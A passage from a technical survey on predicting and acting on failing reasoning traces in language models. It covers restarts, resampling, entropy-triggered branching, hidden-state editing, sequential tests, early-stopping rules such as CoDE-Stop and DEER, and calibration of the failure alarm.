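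With restarts, the larger of the path-finding models gave valid answers to 98.9% to 99.7% of the graph problems, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% for models without the abort training. This took an average of at most 1.09 attempts per problem. On the arithmetic task, the share of valid answers rose from about 41% to 49%, but the average number of attempts rose from 1.1 to 3.7. On mazes, the share of valid answers rose by 9.3 percentage points, with an average of 1.7 attempts. The maze comparison favours the model with restarts because the other model had only one attempt.

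These models detect an invalid step just after making it, so they don't forecast failure. They also miss errors in which every step is valid. About a fifth of the maze answers ended in the wrong place, with or without the abort training. The training also made the smaller models' first attempts on the largest graphs valid about 11 percentage points less often.

Restarting works well when the model has a fair chance on each attempt and something reliably recognises the failures. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability π, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

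1 − (1 − π)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability π, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 88% when π is 0.5 but only 6% when π is 0.02. An operator gets the full benefit only by recognising the successful attempt, and an unreliable monitor may discard it.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much of this benefit their probe could capture. They sampled several complete traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest risk score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. A perfect checker would pick a correct answer whenever the samples included one.

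| Model and attempts | Random choice | Lowest risk score | Majority vote | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 3 | 59 | 58 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8 | 60 | 63 | 67 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 12 | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

When choosing among attempts at the same problem, the probe did little better than a random choice and never beat a majority vote, which is consistent with its modest AUROC within problems. DeepConf, which compares those attempts with each other, is better suited to this task.

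### How recovery changes with time

Resampling from an earlier point keeps the sound part of a trace, if the operator can find it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, measured how the chance of recovery changes along wrong traces. They sampled several rollouts from segments of each trace and counted a segment as recovered if at least one rollout reached the right answer. The recovery rate was 62.9% for segments in the first fifth of the trace and 24.9% for those in the last. It also depended on token entropy, and was 58.3% for the most uncertain segments but at most 12.3% for segments with low entropy. The paper's text describes this as ordinary resampling, but a figure caption describes it as recovery with edited hidden states.

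The researchers count a recovery if any of several rollouts succeeds, so an operator with only one retry would recover less often. They used ten rollouts per segment to build their training data. If they used ten here too, and every segment in a given fifth had the same chance of success, a single rollout would succeed about 9% of the time in the first fifth and 3% in the last. The true averages could be higher, because that chance probably varies a great deal between segments.

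The decline doesn't show that reacting quickly to an error helps. Many segments in the first fifth probably come before any mistake, so a rollout from there is almost a fresh attempt. A segment in the last fifth usually comes after the mistake and everything the model built on it. Ten new attempts from the problem itself would be a useful comparison. If at least one of the ten also succeeded for 63% of the traces, going back to an early point would save a few tokens compared with restarting but would not improve the odds of success.

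The results of *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* suggest that errors made early may also be easier to correct. Wang and colleagues report no control for the kind of error. To separate the two effects, a researcher could group traces by when the error occurred and resample at fixed distances after it.

Wang and colleagues' intervention, DynaSteer, is a more practical test of timing. It computes the average token entropy of each sentence the model writes. If a sentence's entropy is unusually high and the sentence comes early enough in the trace, DynaSteer discards it, adjusts some of the model's hidden states, and has the model write the sentence again. The table shows how two changes affected Qwen3-1.7B. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the average number of extra tokens per problem.

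| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.9%, 29 | 74.8%, 107 | 47.5%, 192 |
| Also acts late in the trace | 82.9%, 47 | 74.0%, 252 | 47.5%, 475 |
| Acts on every early sentence, uncertain or not | 81.7%, 39 | 75.2%, 233 | 45.0%, 239 |

Late interventions more than doubled the extra tokens on the two harder sets without improving accuracy. Acting only early therefore saved compute with little or no loss of correct answers. The test doesn't show what late interventions could achieve on their own, since the model had already received the early ones.

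### Branching where the model is uncertain

Zhu and colleagues also act at uncertain points, but without editing hidden states. Their method, GUARD, checks the token entropy at the start of each paragraph. If it is higher than 90% of the values so far in that trace, GUARD tries three 200-token continuations. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token limit, GUARD stops branching. From then on, if the model is about to write "Wait", GUARD makes it end its reasoning and answer.

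The table compares GUARD with a majority vote over four attempts and with Reflexion, a method in which the model criticises its work and tries again. Reflexion had an advantage in this test because an answer key identified its wrong answers. Each cell gives the average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, then the average number of tokens written.

| Model | No intervention | Vote over four | Reflexion | GUARD |
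|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2%, 6,600 | 42.6%, 24,400 | 43.8%, 9,800 | 45.0%, 7,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3%, 6,000 | 53.4%, 21,800 | 58.2%, 8,600 | 59.8%, 6,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8%, 6,600 | 63.1%, 21,800 | 68.9%, 9,300 | 71.3%, 7,500 |

Much of GUARD's gain depends on the forced stop near the end, so it is weaker evidence for acting at moments of uncertainty than it looks. Without the forced stop, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above no intervention. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model solved 10 without intervention, 11 with branching alone and 18 with the full method. The forced stop probably helps because it produces an answer from traces that would otherwise reach the token limit without one.

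Branching still seems to contribute to accuracy when the forced stop is used, since removing any one of the three continuations lowered accuracy to between 54.3% and 57.1%. Zhu and colleagues' ablations don't include forced stopping without branching, so the effect of forced stopping alone is unknown.

Average accuracy also depended on when the forced stop became active. It was 55.3% with 10% of the token limit left, 59.8% with 20%, 57.7% with 30% and 57.0% with 40%. The researchers compared these settings on the same problems they used for the main results, so the advantage of 20% may be partly luck. Still, a late response can be worthwhile when a trace is running out of tokens.

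### Changing the method with a prompt

Sourav and Balwani achieved the largest improvement with a prompt written for one mistake, their models' tendency to call unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. The prompt tells the model to search for a proof that no assignment works, and it raised accuracy from 13.3% to 85.0%.

They applied the prompt to cases they already knew to be failures. During live monitoring, an operator would not know whether a formula is satisfiable, and the role statistics gave almost no early warning of these failures. The operator might therefore have to use the prompt on every formula, including satisfiable ones, where searching for a contradiction could lead the model away from a right answer. Suppose one formula in five is unsatisfiable and the prompt raises accuracy on these by the full 71.7 points. Overall accuracy would rise by about 14 points, but that gain would disappear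 if the prompt also changed the model's answers from right to wrong on 18% of the satisfiable formulas. The prompt should be tested on satisfiable formulas before anyone uses it this way.

General requests to think again have had much smaller effects. Yuan and colleagues asked two Qwen2.5 models to review their finished solutions and correct any errors. Doing this for every problem lowered both models' accuracy by three percentage points. Using the probe to choose between the original and revised answers left accuracy unchanged. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

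That last result removes the monitor's errors from the comparison by assuming perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong. Self-correction then gained one point, while sampling three fresh attempts and keeping any right answer would have gained 13 or 14. For these models, a better monitor would have done little for self-correction but could have made resampling much more effective.

Wang and colleagues inserted a similar prompt, "Wait", into the trace wherever entropy was high. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 84.0% to 84.2% for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 47.8% to 46.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. Sourav and Balwani's prompt probably worked better because it supplied a method the model had not been using, whereas "Wait" doesn't indicate what to do differently.

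### Editing the hidden states

If a probe can detect a coming failure in the hidden states, changing those states might prevent it. Yuan and colleagues tried this by subtracting the direction their probe associates with errors:

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ,

where h is the hidden state, ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. At α = 1, the edit removes everything that h contains along that direction. Larger values push h the opposite way.

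The gains were small and inconsistent. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at α = 8. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 60% without the edit to 64% at α = 8.

In another experiment, the researchers took problems that a model solved only some of the time and copied hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. They also tried mixing those states with the new attempt's own, and subtracting the error direction as before.

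| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Mix in 30% of those states | 52% | 20% |
| Mix in 50% of those states | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Only the 7-billion-parameter model clearly improved, from 33% to 47%. The percentages are consistent with samples of 23 and 15 problems, in which case the rise amounts to two more right answers.

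Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal. Their experiments show that this probe's direction is a poor tool for repairing errors. The patching experiment is weaker evidence about causes, because states copied from one text may not fit another. An equal mixture of original and copied states did more damage than full replacement, which suggests that the edit disrupted the model's processing in general. None of their four interventions (steering, selection, self-correction and patching) used an early warning to decide when to act, so the results provide little evidence about timing.

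DynaSteer's edits were more successful. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 69.2% to 74.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 47.8% to 52.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 84.0% to 86.2% for Qwen3-8B. Rewriting uncertain sentences probably doesn't explain these gains by itself, since a much weaker edit gave Qwen3-1.7B only 69.8%. Wang and colleagues derived their directions by comparing sentences from which all ten rollouts succeeded with sentences from which all ten failed, and they used separate directions for different patterns of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues used a single direction learned from the last token of 100 finished traces. Either difference might explain DynaSteer's better results.

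There is also evidence that a failed trace can contain hidden states that lead to the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B worked through GSM8K problems step by step. The researchers then gave each model the same question with an instruction to answer immediately. Just before it answered, they replaced its current hidden state with one from the same layer in the step-by-step trace.

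Without this replacement, the immediate answers were right 8.7% of the time for Llama and 19.8% for Qwen. At least one replacement led to the right answer on 99.5% of the questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Llama's step-by-step traces had failed on about 200 questions, and for all but six of these, at least one state from the failed trace led to the right answer.

These percentages are upper bounds because the researchers tried every token of the trace at about half of the layers and counted a question as recovered if any attempt succeeded. For a Llama trace of average length, that is nearly 3,000 attempts per question, and identifying one that worked requires the answer key. Some successes also came from the disturbance itself, since random vectors of the same length produced the right answer in 20.7% of the cases where a real state had worked.

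States from early in the trace were the most useful. For Llama, 33.6% of replacements from the first quarter succeeded, compared with 22.0% from the last. Early states may work largely by prompting a new attempt, rather than by containing the solution. They more often made the model write out full reasoning despite the instruction to answer immediately, and replacements that had this effect succeeded 62.5% of the time. When the model could write at length, the best single choice of early position and layer recovered 80% of all questions, close to the 84.6% it solved by ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

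*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests a single edit per question based on these findings. The researchers averaged the hidden states that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Before the model answered, they rotated its hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Across 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of immediate answers from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. With step-by-step reasoning instead, the models reached 69% and 77%, respectively.

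However, building each direction requires knowing the right answer in advance. When the researchers instead used one average direction per task, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without an edit. They suggest training a model to predict the direction from the question, so that the answer would not be needed, but leave this to future work.

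## Choosing when to raise the alarm

A monitor usually predicts failure more accurately with more of the trace, but a later alarm saves fewer tokens. The best time to raise the alarm depends on how much the operator values a right answer compared with the tokens spent on it.

### What an early alarm gains and loses

Suppose a model writes 100 traces of 20,000 tokens each, 40 of which will fail. The operator aborts every flagged trace and can check for warnings only once, at token 5,000 or 15,000. The early alarm catches 60% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The late alarm catches 85% with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

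| | No alarm | Alarm at 5,000 | Alarm at 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures aborted | 0 | 24 | 34 |
| Successes aborted | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Tokens saved | 0 | 450,000 | 185,000 |
| Right answers left | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Tokens spent per right answer | 33,300 | 28,700 | 31,800 |

The early alarm aborts fewer traces but saves 15,000 tokens on each, compared with 5,000 for the late one. It saves 265,000 more tokens overall and loses three more right answers. It is therefore better if a right answer is worth less than about 88,000 tokens.

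The early alarm saves 75,000 tokens for each success it loses, and the late alarm saves about 62,000. If a right answer is worth more than 75,000 tokens, switching the monitor off is better than using either alarm. Below that value, the early alarm is best. The late alarm is more accurate, but it is never the best choice here, and it would become useful only if its false-alarm rate fell to about 4%.

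The same reasoning gives a rule for a single trace. Let v be the value of a right answer in tokens, m the number of tokens left, and r the estimated risk of failure. Aborting saves m tokens and gives up an expected (1 − r) × v, so it pays if

r > 1 − m/v.

With v = 60,000, the operator should abort if the risk of failure is above 75% with 15,000 tokens remaining, but only if it is above 92% with 5,000 remaining. The threshold should rise as the trace proceeds because a later abort saves fewer tokens.

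### When a restart beats continuing

If the operator can try the same problem again, a natural measure of a right answer's value is the expected number of tokens needed to get one from fresh attempts. If each fresh attempt takes L tokens and succeeds with probability π, a success takes 1/π attempts on average, so the value is G = L/π tokens.

Now suppose that the current trace has m tokens left and a chance p of succeeding. Restarting costs G on average. Continuing costs m tokens, plus G if the trace fails, or m + (1 − p) × G. Continuing is cheaper if m < p × G, which is the same as

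p/m > π/L.

The operator should continue only if the chance of success per remaining token is higher than that of a fresh attempt.

If a fresh attempt uses 20,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, the expected number of tokens needed to get a success by restarting, G, is about 33,300. A trace with a 20% chance of success is worth continuing if it has 5,000 tokens left, because continuing, and restarting if it fails, takes about 31,700 tokens on average. With 15,000 tokens left, that average rises to 41,700, so restarting immediately is better. Continuing uses fewer tokens on average only if the trace's chance of success is above 15% in the first case or 45% in the second.

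The early alarm in the previous example produces this second case. It flags 30 traces, each with 15,000 tokens left, and six of them (20%) would succeed. If all 100 traces were attempts at one problem, the operator should restart every flagged one. Using the alarm on the fresh attempts too would lower the average number of tokens they use per success to 28,700 and raise the break-even chance from 45% to 52%.

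The rule assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures. π must also be the success rate for this particular problem, which will be below average if the alarm fired because the problem is hard. If π were 0.1 instead of 0.6, G would be 200,000 tokens, and a trace with a 20% chance of success would be worth continuing even with 15,000 tokens left.

The operator must also be able to recognise a success, for example by running tests on a program. Otherwise the operator cannot know when to stop trying.

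Estimating p is difficult in live use. Chen and colleagues used 36 rollouts per trace to estimate the chance of escaping a wrong commitment, which is far too many for a live monitor. *Re²* (2026) instead compares continuing from part of a wrong trace with reasoning from scratch, then uses reinforcement learning to train models to restart when an attempt looks unpromising.

### Sequential tests and early classification

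Statisticians have studied the choice between deciding now and collecting more evidence since the 1940s. Wald (1945) set out the main method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Applied to reasoning traces, it tracks the log-likelihood ratio

R = log [P(observations | the trace fails) / P(observations | the trace succeeds)].

The monitor raises an alarm when R reaches an upper threshold, clears the trace when R reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps reading. The thresholds depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed failure that the operator accepts. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) leaves the choice of both risks to the investigator. For a 5% chance of each error, the thresholds are about 2.94 and −2.94.

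Suppose, as an invented example, that the model retracts something in 30% of paragraphs in failing traces and 10% in succeeding ones. Each paragraph with a retraction adds log 3, or 1.10, to R, and each paragraph without one subtracts 0.25. Three retractions in a row would trigger an alarm, and 12 paragraphs without any would clear the trace.

Wald's test is designed to reach a decision with few observations, and Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with equally low error risks needs fewer on average. But the standard test treats observations as independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas paragraphs of reasoning depend on one another and change in character from start to end.

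Early classification of time series drops that assumption and learns from complete, labelled examples instead. Its usual loss is

loss = C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t),

where C_m is the cost of predicting class ŷ when the true class is y, and C_d is a cost of delay that grows with time t. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, credit this formulation to a 2015 paper by Dachraoui and colleagues.

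They distinguish *myopic* rules, which use only the current evidence, from *non-myopic* rules, which also estimate what waiting would achieve. Their non-myopic methods sort past series into groups, use the groups the new series resembles to estimate the expected loss from deciding at each future time, and decide now only if no later time has a lower estimated loss. In their experiments, these methods beat a strong myopic one under a wide range of delay penalties.

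The rule r > 1 − m/v is myopic. It ignores the option of waiting for more evidence, so it can abort too soon. Suppose v is 60,000 tokens, the risk is 80% and 15,000 tokens remain. Aborting now saves 15,000 tokens and gives up an expected 0.2 × 60,000 = 12,000, for a net gain of 3,000. But if the model is about to check its result and the outcome will be clear after another 2,000 tokens, waiting and then aborting only if the trace is failing saves 0.8 × 13,000 = 10,400 tokens on average and loses no successes.

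Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, apply this idea to reasoning models, although their method makes the model answer when it stops instead of discarding the trace. The reward for stopping is the accuracy of the answer minus λ times the number of tokens written. A right answer is therefore worth 1/λ tokens, and for one model their nonzero settings of λ correspond to values from 10,000 to a million. If A is the chance that an immediate answer would be right, the best achievable reward from that point on is

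V = max{A, E[V after the next step − λ × tokens in that step]}.

The model should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. Two prefixes with the same A may need different decisions, because one may be close to a solution and the other stuck. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best fixed threshold on A can do worse than the optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even if A is known exactly. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. In tests on mathematics, the trained rule shortened traces by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. However, the training data excluded traces that did not finish within 15,000 tokens, so it contained few of the failures that waste the most tokens.

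A fixed probability threshold is competitive across many datasets, according to Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) in *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, though they also say that non-myopic methods consistently do better. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a benchmark, found that different methods gave the best trade-off at different balances of costs. Two methods waited until about halfway through the series regardless of the balance.

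The value of stopping early also changes over time. Renault and colleagues give the example of a factory that can recover some material from a defective part early in production but often none once the part has cured. For a language model, the value of saved tokens depends on how busy the servers are. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops searches whose remaining branches look unable to reach an acceptable score and gives the freed capacity to other requests. Combined with parallel search, this made the slowest 1% of requests up to 2.83 times faster than they were with one-at-a-time search.

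To adjust the threshold to new costs, an operator needs to know whether flagged traces would have succeeded. Aborting a trace prevents the operator from finding out, but letting a random share of flagged traces finish would provide this information.

### Why early backtracking is often harmless

A model that retracts a step may be failing or may be correcting itself. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied the difference in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line of the traces from 0 to 100 for how strongly it backtracked. The paper calls a group of backtracks a *burst* if each began within 500 words of the one before.

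The table gives their results for the 2024 problems, counting lines that scored at least 20, 30 or 40. The ranges cover these three thresholds.

| | Right traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | 99.8–99.9% |
| First backtrack (median) | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth backtracks | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Bursts of two or more backtracks per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
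| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |

An alarm that fired at the first backtrack would flag nearly every trace, and would usually fire earlier in traces that succeed than in those that fail. An early correction is often harmless because the model has built little on the mistake and has time to find another approach. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that models returned to an abandoned line of reasoning in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, and that the detour typically used extra tokens without preventing a correct answer.

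Length accounts for much of the difference in the number of bursts, since both groups have about one burst per 3,000 words (median length divided by average number of bursts). The higher rate of backtracking near the end of wrong traces is better evidence of a real difference, because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found it at matched points in the trace. But acting on a warning in the last twentieth of a trace would save little.

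Wrong traces were also longer and had more bursts in all 11 other combinations of model and question set the researchers examined. This is good evidence that the pattern is general, but it is not good evidence that the pattern predicts failure early.

### An exit policy at 2,000 words

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi then built an alarm that uses only the part of the trace written so far. At 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 12,000 words, a logistic regression estimates the risk of failure from six features, including the rate of backtracking, the size of the largest burst and the position of the first severe backtrack. At 2,000 words, the alarm can fire only if the trace already contains at least two backtracks. They trained the policy on problems other than the test problems and tested it by replaying finished traces.

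They compared the burst policy with a length cutoff, which keeps only traces that finish within the limit, and with a simpler filter based only on the rate of backtracking. They measured *retained accuracy*, the accuracy of the traces that remain after filtering. The last column gives the share of traces that the burst policy exits.

| Problems | Words | Burst policy | Backtracking rate only | Length cutoff | Traces exited |
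|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,000 | 73.5% | 73.4% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| 2024 | 5,000 | 68.2% | 71.4% | 45.7% | 64.6% |
| 2024 | 8,000 | 73.9% | 76.0% | 71.9% | 42.7% |
| 2024 | 12,000 | 79.4% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 26.8% |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 6.7% | 27.0% |
| 2025 | 5,000 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 35.9% | 49.1% |
| 2025 | 8,000 | 64.1% | 64.4% | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 71.7% | 35.0% |

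The cutoff is a very weak baseline at 2,000 words because it discards 99.8% of the traces, which makes the policy's advantage there look enormous. The cutoff's scores of 10.0% and 6.7% correspond to solving three and two problems out of 30, which suggests that a problem with no surviving trace counts as zero.

A fairer comparison is with no filter, which scores 73.2% and 64.5% on the two sets. At 2,000 words, the policy stops roughly a quarter of the traces early and scores 0.3 points higher than no filter on one set and no higher on the other. If the scores are averages over problems, as the cutoff's scores appear to be, flagging a quarter of each problem's traces at random would do about as well. At 5,000 words, the policy does worse than no filter on both sets.

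The simpler filter matches or beats the burst policy in most comparisons. Adding burst features to the backtracking rate improved the fit of the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.001 at 2,000 words), so bursts may contain some extra information, but not enough to improve decisions about when to raise the alarm.

Retained accuracy is also the wrong measure for choosing when to act, because it ignores the right answers that the filter discards and the tokens that the filter saves. In the example of 100 traces, retained accuracy is 60% with no alarm, 77% with the early alarm and 90% with the late one, yet the late alarm is never the best choice, whatever a right answer is worth. Similarly, the 12,000-word cutoff raised retained accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 80.6% by dropping 29.9% of the traces, but only 26.8% of the traces were wrong, so it must have dropped some right ones.

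### Stopping when confidence stays unstable

Wrong traces can use much more compute than right ones. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that right traces on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000. Their method, CoDE-Stop, ends a trace when the model is confident in an answer or when its confidence has been unstable for too long.

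Each time the model writes "Wait", CoDE-Stop makes it give an answer and records the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence, cᵢ. It stops if this reaches a threshold that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two checks. It also counts a check as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55.

The left side projects the next confidence value by assuming that the latest change repeats. A confidence of 0.60 is unstable if the previous value was 0.70, because the projection is 0.50, but not if the previous value was 0.50, because the projection is then 0.70.

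CoDE-Stop calculates a *degeneration score* by adding up a weight for each unstable check. The weight is log(T_k/Tᵢ) + 1, where Tᵢ is the token position of that check and T_k is the current position. If checks at tokens 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 were all unstable, their weights at token 4,000 would be 2.39, 1.69 and 1, for a score of 5.08. This is below the limit of 5.3 used for Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, so the model would continue.

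Early checks get more weight because Hosseini and colleagues found that early confidence separated right traces from wrong ones better than late confidence. Models grew more confident as a trace went on, even when they were wrong.

When CoDE-Stop ends the reasoning early, it makes the model answer, so a false alarm does not necessarily lose a right answer. The table compares it with full reasoning and with DEER, an earlier rule that stops at a fixed confidence level. Each cell gives the average accuracy over four sets of mathematics and science problems, then the average number of tokens per trace, including those used by the checks. The last column compares CoDE-Stop with full reasoning.

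| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop | Tokens saved per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4%, 8,344 | 77.4%, 6,294 | 76.9%, 5,960 | about 159,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3%, 7,532 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 78.1%, 4,287 | about 62,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0%, 7,514 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 63.3%, 5,848 | about 62,000 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2%, 5,729 | 72.0%, 4,830 | 71.3%, 4,622 | about 58,000 |

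DEER alone provides most of the token savings. Switching from DEER to CoDE-Stop saves only about 26,000 to 67,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer lost, depending on the model. DEER is the better choice for an operator who values a correct answer at more than that many tokens.

The degeneration score partly measures length. Hosseini and colleagues calculate that if a constant share q of checks is unstable, the score after K checks is about 2qK. With a limit of 5.3, a trace with one unstable check in four would stop after about 11 checks, and a trace with one in ten after about 27. When the researchers rescaled the weights so that longer traces no longer built up higher scores, nearly all the savings disappeared. The score did more than track length, though, since at the same accuracy CoDE-Stop used fewer tokens on wrong traces than DEER with a 40-step limit.

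The limit also depends on the kind of problem. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.9 on grade-school problems and 5.3 on AIME, in proportion to the usual number of checks. An operator who receives mixed problems would have to estimate each one's difficulty first, or the alarm would tend to cut off hard problems too soon.

### An audit of ten stopping rules

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested CoDE-Stop, DEER and eight other methods on five open models and eight question sets. They replayed the same recorded traces for every method and counted the tokens used for checks and final answers, which can exceed the tokens saved by stopping early. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, a method called Think or Not shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 8,344 to 6,595 tokens, but its checks brought the total to 11,668.

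The table gives accuracy on mathematics and science. For each problem, the *oracle* uses the answer key to choose the smallest of 12 token budgets that gives a correct answer.

| Model | Full reasoning | Oracle | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4% | 70.3% | 57.3% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 86.5% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 89.1% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
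| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 50.8% |

CoDE-Stop lost more than 20 percentage points on four of the five models, compared with at most 5.2 in its original evaluation. The models and question sets differ between the two evaluations, and differences in tuning may also contribute, because the method's limit has to suit the model and the questions. Whatever the cause, the original results are a poor guide to how the method would perform in a new setting.

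Nguyen and colleagues summarise each method with a score called TITE. For each accuracy level between answering without reasoning and the oracle, they find the smallest per-problem token limit at which the method reaches that accuracy. They divide the oracle's limit by the method's, cap the ratio at 1, and average the ratios across levels, counting levels the method never reaches as zero. No method scored above 0.468 on any model or subject. On gpt-oss-20b, a rule that kept the full accuracy of 82.4% on mathematics and science scored 0.191 because it saved few tokens, while DEER scored 0.381 with an accuracy of 77.3%.

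The oracle is a generous standard because it has up to 12 chances to find a right answer and can identify one when it appears. On yes-or-no questions, lucky guesses alone could raise its accuracy well above what any real rule could achieve.

For most methods, the main cause of failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026), one of the worst affected, trains a classifier to stop a trace once the model's final answer first appears, whether right or wrong. In the paper's own tests, this shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average. In the audit, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the classifier, and using it cut R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics and science from 76.6% to 28.6%.

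Confidence checks also transferred poorly to other subjects. In one programming example, the first 20 tokens of the model's answer were only imports and a function declaration, so its confidence in them did little to predict whether the program would work. On questions that test factual accuracy, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to 46.5%, compared with 52.4% when the model answered without reasoning.

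Waiting is also risky, because a model can abandon a right answer. Nguyen and colleagues took traces where one method had stopped at a right answer and checked the answers at other methods' later stopping points. For gpt-oss-20b, fewer than 4% of these later answers were wrong on the three mathematics sets, but 13.3% were wrong on graduate-level science questions. Li and colleagues found that between a sixth and a third of failing traces on their puzzles and planning tasks had contained a correct solution. For such traces, the best response to a warning would be to recover the earlier answer, which would be lost if the run were aborted.

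Even a right answer may come with weaker support if the model stops early. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score how well the shortened reasoning justified the answer. Among right answers, the score was lower than with full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. This matters little if only the answer counts, but more if a person has to check the reasoning before relying on the answer.

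## Calibrating the alarm and limiting false alarms

The abort rule in the previous section works only if the estimated risk is accurate. In that section's example, a right answer is worth 60,000 tokens and the trace has 15,000 tokens left, so an 80% estimated risk of failure triggers an abort. If such traces really fail half the time, each abort saves 15,000 tokens but loses an average of 30,000 tokens' worth of right answers. An operator can correct the estimates, or avoid relying on their accuracy by choosing a threshold that limits how many traces the monitor aborts that would have succeeded.

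### Measuring and correcting calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts traces into bins by estimated risk and averages the mismatch in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average estimated risk in bin b − share of failures in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of traces in bin b and N is the total. The *Brier score* is the average squared error of the individual estimates:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

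where pᵢ is the estimated risk of trace i, and yᵢ is 1 if the trace failed and 0 if it succeeded. Lower is better for both.

Here are both measures for the ten invented traces in the first section, with one bin for estimates below 0.50 and one for the rest.

| Estimates | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.83 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Every score halved | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
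| 0.40 for every trace | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last row has a perfect ECE because 40% of the traces fail, but it is useless as a warning because it doesn't separate failures from successes, which the Brier score penalises. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the original scores have an ECE of 0.25, mainly because one or two traces in a bin are too few to estimate the true failure rate well.

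*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to correct estimates that are too extreme. It converts each estimate p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back:

p′ = σ(z / T).

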